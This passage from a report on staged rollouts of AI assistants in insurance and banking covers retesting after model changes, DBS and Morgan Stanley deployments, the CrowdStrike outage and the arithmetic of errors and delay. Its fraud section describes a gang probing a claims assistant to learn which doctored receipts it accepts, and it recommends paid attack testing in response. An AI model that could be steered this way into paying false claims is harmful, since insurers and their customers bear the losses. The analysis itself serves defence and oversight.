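### Changes that void earlier evidence

The assistant may have changed between passing step 2 and reaching step 4. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void the evidence for an agent's reliability, including a new kind of work, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the firm tested. Smaller changes may need only a partial retest. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that approval could lapse automatically after a set number of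 days unless the firm renews it.

The insurer can decide in advance what each change will require.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | Fresh claims, hard cases and repeated runs, since any decision could change |
| New prompt or reference document | Claims the new wording is meant to affect, plus a random sample to find side effects |
| New tool or permission | Payment limits, duplicate payments, interrupted tasks and the kill switch |
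| New policy wording | Claims that depend on the changed terms |
| Different customer mix | The error rate for each group, weighted by its new share |
| Fewer or busier handlers | The catch rate on planted errors |

A short edit to a prompt can matter as much as a new model. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, one instruction about an applicant's career and home area halved a model's approvals for applicants with Black names compared with those with white names.

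A change in customers is easy to miss because the software hasn't changed. In the earlier test of hard claims, the weighted error rate was about 0.4% because sublet flats made up only 2% of real claims. If the insurer started selling through letting agents and that share rose to 10%, the error rate would be about 1.1% (0.9 × 0.29% + 0.1 × 8%), above the limit.

The insurer can check a new model version by running it and the old version on the same 5,000 recent claims and grading only those where they differ. Suppose they disagree on 50, and graders find that the old version was right in 35 and the new one in 15. The new version made 20 more errors, which raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. If the old rate was 0.8%, the new one is about 1.2%, so the insurer should reject the update. At 15 minutes a claim, grading the 50 claims takes 12.5 hours, compared with 1,250 hours for all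 5,000.

Like the comparison with handlers in shadow mode, comparing the updated model with the old one doesn't reveal mistakes that both make, so it can't replace the original test. But it can show whether the update has made things worse, which is often what urgently needs checking when a supplier is about to withdraw the old model.

Automatic checks can help between larger tests. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for managing AI coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each type of task. An agent automatically loses that autonomy if replayed tests or evidence from live use show that a measure has crossed its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. The insurer could rerun a fixed set of claims every night. A sudden change in the score would be a good reason to stop. A steady score would be weaker evidence of safety, because the supplier may have tuned the assistant to those claims.

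Completing the steps could easily take more than a year, and the supplier may replace the model several times before the assistant reaches the last one. If every update sent the assistant back to step 1, it might never finish. The insurer can instead test a new version in shadow mode while the old one continues at its current step, then assign the new version 500 payments a month before it takes over the rest. Evidence about the payment limits and the handlers still counts if neither has changed.

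### DBS's credit memos

DBS uses AI agents to draft the credit memos that help it decide whether to lend to large and mid-sized companies. On 19 August 2026, the bank announced that it had extended the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers after a pilot with 150 users, according to The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit*. The agents carry out more than 70 tasks, drawing on annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records.

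DBS increased the number of users tenfold but kept a person in charge of each memo. Relationship managers question the system about its conclusions and ask for supporting evidence, according to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. The bank's chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, said that agents' capabilities were improving perhaps five times as fast as the controls on them, and that the controls had to catch up before the bank would let agents act autonomously.

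DBS also limits the number of steps in each chain of agents and checks the work between stages, because long chains make failures harder to trace. Longer chains also give errors more chances to occur. If each of 70 tasks were done correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about half the memos would be free of errors (0.99^70). Most of those errors might be trivial, but a wrong debt figure could affect the loan.

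finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that preparing memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and that DBS wants to cut this by at least 30%. A 30% cut would free up to 12% of a manager's time, but this is a target, not a result from the pilot. Neither finews.asia nor Computer Weekly reported how many drafts contained errors, how many of those errors staff caught, or what results the bank required before expanding the pilot. DBS may well have this information, but another bank can't use the rollout as evidence that its own drafts would be accurate enough.

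### Morgan Stanley's adviser assistant

Morgan Stanley tested its assistant with 1,000 financial advisers before launch, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*. The assistant went live in September 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave advisers access to about 100,000 research reports and other documents. Advisers asked it mainly about the bank's research, administrative tasks such as opening a retirement account, and specialist subjects outside their usual work (Estrada, 2023, *Morgan Stanley debuts a new tool for employees*).

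The bank later added Debrief, which turns recorded client meetings into notes and draft emails, and then offered its AI tools to other wealth management staff, according to InvestmentNews' *Wirehouse rolls out AI tools throughout its wealth management division*. Advisers still review and edit Debrief's output before finalising it. The original assistant also links its answers to source documents, as Sisodia notes, so an adviser can check an answer before repeating it to a client.

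The fullest account of the testing is *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, published by the supplier, OpenAI. Advisers and prompt engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The bank also ran sample questions every day to look for weaknesses, much like the insurer's nightly rerun. The assistant could answer 7,000 questions at first and later, according to a Morgan Stanley executive, "any question" from the 100,000 documents.

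OpenAI reports that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant and that follow-ups with clients now take hours instead of days. It describes how the bank graded the answers but doesn't report the grades. High adoption is some evidence that advisers find the tool useful, since they would probably abandon one that was obviously wrong every day. They would be much less likely to notice an error in one answer out of 200, especially on specialist subjects, where they use the tool because they don't know the answer.

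## What staged rollouts miss and what they cost

DBS and Morgan Stanley both expanded their systems in steps, but the published accounts can't show whether doing so prevented any harm. Showing that would require comparing firms that staged similar systems with firms that launched them all at once. The two rollout studies from software companies don't make this comparison either. Zhao and colleagues compared ways of staging, using data from one Uber rollout with an artificial fault, and Li, Mao and Bojinov used simulations.

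The case for staging in financial AI rests mostly on arithmetic and on analogy with other software. A fault that reaches 5% of customers harms fewer people than one that reaches them all, provided someone notices it in time. A comparison between firms that stage their launches and firms that don't would be hard to interpret, because firms careful enough to stage probably also test more and train their staff better.

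### The CrowdStrike update

A well-documented recent failure came from a security software update released without staging. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company sent out a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, more than 8 million Windows systems were repeatedly crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

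The file specified what Falcon should look for, using up to 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer. Falcon supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody had noticed because the 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The company had also released four earlier files of this type without trouble, none of which needed the 21st value.

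CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't stage these smaller files, which it designed for responding quickly to new threats, and after the crash it concluded that it should have. It now sends each file to a small group first, waits for data on the effects, and then widens or reverses the release.

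If the company had started with 1% of those 8 million machines and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed. That is strong evidence for staging where a fault is immediate and obvious. A wrong denial from the insurer's assistant is neither, because the customer receives a letter and the software keeps running normally. The crash is close to the best case for staging, and staging would probably help less in claims or lending.

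The four earlier releases are also a warning about promotion criteria. CrowdStrike lists their success among its reasons for trusting the new file, but that success was no evidence about a value none of them had used. The insurer would make the same mistake if it promoted the assistant after thousands of good decisions on claims and then sold a policy with a clause that none of those claims had involved.

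### Errors too rare for a pilot

Suppose that in one of every 20,000 claims, the assistant reveals a customer's new address in a letter to a violent former partner who is still named on the policy. At 10,000 claims a month, this would happen about six times a year. The insurer's pilot covered 6,000 assisted claims, so it had a 74% chance of including no such letter. To show at 95% confidence that the error is rarer than one in 20,000, the insurer would need about 60,000 claims without one. That is all its claims for six months, with somebody checking every letter.

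Once an employee has thought of this error, the insurer can prevent it by using separate software to remove addresses from any letter to a second policyholder, which is better than trying to measure how often the error happens. For errors that nobody has thought of, firms could learn from each other. If ten insurers' systems had the same weakness and each insurer ran a pilot of 6,000 claims, there would be a 95% chance of the error appearing at least once across the ten pilots.

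The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends, as a medium priority, a collection of AI incidents and near misses that firms could share voluntarily and without being named. This would help only if firms noticed their errors and described them in enough detail for others to check their own systems.

### Harm that appears years later

Suppose a bank rolls out an advice tool in stages over 15 months, and unsuitable advice takes five years to visibly damage a customer's finances. The tool will have passed every stage almost four years before the bank sees the first results. A lender can cap the number of loans whose outcomes it doesn't yet know, but the same kind of cap is impractical for this tool. If the bank set the cap at 500 customers, the tool could advise only about 100 people a year.

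The bank can instead have experts judge the advice when the tool gives it, as testers would with the flat buyer's ISA. But the experts can't catch a mistaken assumption that they share with the tool, for example about how long people will live or what care will cost in 2045.

Human advisers' mistakes also take years to appear, so the delay alone isn't a reason to prefer them. But the AI tool may repeat one mistake to every customer, so the bank has good reason not to let it make irreversible choices, such as pension transfers. For other decisions, the bank should keep records that would let it find the affected customers ten years later.

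### Fraud that starts once it pays

A small step can look safe because nobody has yet tried to cheat the system. Suppose a gang must spend £20,000, in time and failed attempts, to learn which doctored receipts the assistant accepts. The gang could then slip in false claims worth 4% of unapproved payments.

| Step on the insurer's ladder | False claims a month | Gang's monthly income | Time to recover £20,000 |
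|---|---|---|---|
| 500 payments of up to £100 | 20 at £80 | £1,600 | About a year |
| 6,000 payments of up to £500 | 240 at £400 | £96,000 | About six days |

The gang would do better to leave the insurer alone during the first of these steps. A month without problems at that step shows that the assistant can handle ordinary customers, but it is little evidence of how the assistant would handle the gang. Staying longer at each step may not help, because a patient gang can wait for the last step.

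The insurer can pay specialists to attack the assistant before each increase in value. The specialists need about as much time and money as the people who would attack it at the next step, because two days of testing won't match the effort of a gang that expects £96,000 a month. Software can also block repeated use of the same bank account, phone or photograph. The insurer should keep grading random payments after the last step, when fraud is most profitable.

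Attackers' tools are improving too, so the results of an attack test may be out of date within months. According to Lewis Silkin, 80% of respondents to the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

### Errors that many firms share

A firm that stages its own rollout sees only the effects on its own customers. The harm can be much larger if many firms use the same model and it makes the same mistake for all of them.

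Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 2% of applicants who would have repaid, and a refused applicant tries two more lenders. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, fewer than one in 100,000 good applicants are refused by all three (0.02³). If all three use a model with the same blind spot, 2,000 in 100,000 are. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, since they already rely on similar credit records. In every case, each lender would report the same 2% error rate and could pass the same promotion test.

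A shared model also makes the mistake harder to discover. A lender can sometimes check its refusals by looking up whether those applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but if every lender refused them, there are no loans to look up.

In the 2026 survey, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing companies for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin. Two years earlier the figures were 44% for models and 73% for cloud, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Some of the increase may not be real, because the surveys may not have measured concentration in quite the same way.

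The 54% is a share of relationships, each of which could involve a minor tool for summarising meetings or a system that decides loans, so it doesn't mean that half of British finance would fail together. If the three suppliers had equal shares, two relationships picked at random would involve the same one of them only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.18²). But many firms use several suppliers, so two firms are more likely to share one.

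Firms' limited understanding of these systems is at least as worrying. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, but only 24% did for external systems. The Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts for external systems they rated highly material. The insurer may receive compensation under a contract after a failure, but it can't learn from the contract how often the assistant misreads an exclusion.

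A supplier's update can also bypass a customer's own staging. Companies that had stayed one version behind on CrowdStrike's Falcon software could still receive the faulty file in July 2024 if they ran version 7.11 or later. An insurer that has taken a year to roll out a model in stages is in the same position if the supplier can change that model overnight.

Some remedies have to come from suppliers. A supplier could send each update to a few client firms first and let the others choose when to take it, as CrowdStrike now does. Using a second supplier also gives some protection, though members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium warned that failures can be correlated even where the underlying models differ, because firms share other dependencies. The Paypers reported that the FCA expects firms to understand how far they rely on a single model.

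The UK government plan also proposes that independent assessors check AI suppliers against agreed standards, with each firm still responsible for how it uses the product. This would spare hundreds of firms from sending the same questionnaire. But if an assessor missed a fault, every firm relying on the certificate would miss it too. Patel, in *It's still not magic*, describes the general problem that a choice prudent for each firm can be dangerous for the system.

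### When waiting harms more customers

All of these gaps are reasons for more caution, but delay also harms customers if the old process is worse. Suppose the assistant could take over 6,000 small payments a month. Handlers get 4% of them wrong, or 240. If the assistant performs as its tests suggest, it will get 1% wrong, or 60, so each month of delay means 180 more wrong payments.

There is also some chance that the assistant has a fault the tests missed and will get 10% wrong. That is 600 a month, or 360 more than the handlers. Another month of testing would reveal the fault. If the insurer launches now and the fault would run for t months before anyone noticed, launching is better on average as long as the chance of a fault is below:

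180 ÷ (180 + 360 × t)

| Time before anyone notices the fault | Launching now is better if the chance of a fault is below |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% |
| 3 months | 14% |
| 12 months | 4% |

Early use is easiest to defend when the old process makes many errors, a fault would show quickly, and the insurer can repair the harm. Slow detection changes the result more than any other factor in the table. The calculation weights all errors equally, so it can't justify risking severe ones.

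We can use the same numbers to estimate how many avoidable errors the insurer's staged rollout would cause. Suppose the assistant decides 500 payments without approval in the first month and 2,000 a month for the next five, before reaching 6,000 a month. Over those six months, handlers working alone would decide 25,500 payments that the assistant could have decided. With an error rate 3 percentage points higher than the assistant's, they would make 765 avoidable errors.

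Nearly half of the 765 errors come from one badly designed step, which keeps the cap at 2,000 payments for all customers for three months while the insurer collects results from those who sublet their flats. The insurer could avoid 360 errors by raising the cap for other customers during those months and evaluating the two groups separately.

These figures depend heavily on the handlers' 4% error rate. Handlers may do much better on small payments with a matching receipt than on claims in general, and if they too are wrong only 1% of the time, waiting doesn't make decisions less accurate for customers. The insurer has to measure the handlers' error rate on these payments before anyone can cite it as a reason to move faster.

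A rival's launch is a weaker argument for moving quickly. Some members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium questioned whether moving first matters as much in financial services as in technology. They thought returns depended more on access to good data and control over it.

### Telling caution from paralysis

Regulators and government, as well as suppliers, complain that firms are too slow. QA Financial reported that Ed Towers of the FCA wants firms to move beyond proof-of-concept paralysis and "perpetual pilots". The government's plan also calls for moving from isolated pilots to rapid use across the whole sector, though its purpose is to promote growth.

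Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said firms were delayed by bottlenecks in AI skills, by wanting to be able to prove that they met supervisors' expectations, by data protection assessments, and by contracts with suppliers who didn't know banking rules. Removing these obstacles would speed up a launch without weakening any test.

Several participants said that the traditional approach to validation, which emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. A risk team that insists on a full explanation of a large language model's inner workings may never get one, but it can find out in a couple of months whether the assistant makes at most five errors in 1,049 claims.

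Firms can also apply heavy checks where they do little good. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium noted in June 2026 that firms often class generative AI systems as high-risk, which can make it hard to match controls to each system's use. A tool that drafts internal meeting notes doesn't need as much evidence as one that refuses loans, and reviewing it just as heavily leaves experts less time to review the loan tool.

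A careful pilot and a stalled one can look the same from outside. Suppose two insurers each let an assistant handle 100 claims a month. The first grades every decision and will widen the trial after 299 claims without an error. It has also set a date by which it will widen the trial, cancel it or fix the assistant. It could have its answer in three months. The second collects favourable comments from staff and extends the trial every quarter. After two years, its assistant has handled 2,400 claims and the insurer still doesn't know the error rate.

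The second pilot has no end date and no criterion for moving to the next stage. Its customers keep receiving decisions from a system that nobody has shown to be reliable, while everyone else keeps the old process, whatever its faults. Running the pilot longer can't establish whether the system is ready for wider use, because nobody has said what result would be good enough.

Some extensions are reasonable, such as when a storm has distorted the results or the supplier has replaced the model halfway through. The chief risk officer can require anyone who asks for more time to write down what the insurer still needs to learn, how many claims that will take, and which result would lead it to cancel the pilot. If they can't answer, the pilot should end on its original date and the claims should go back to the handlers.
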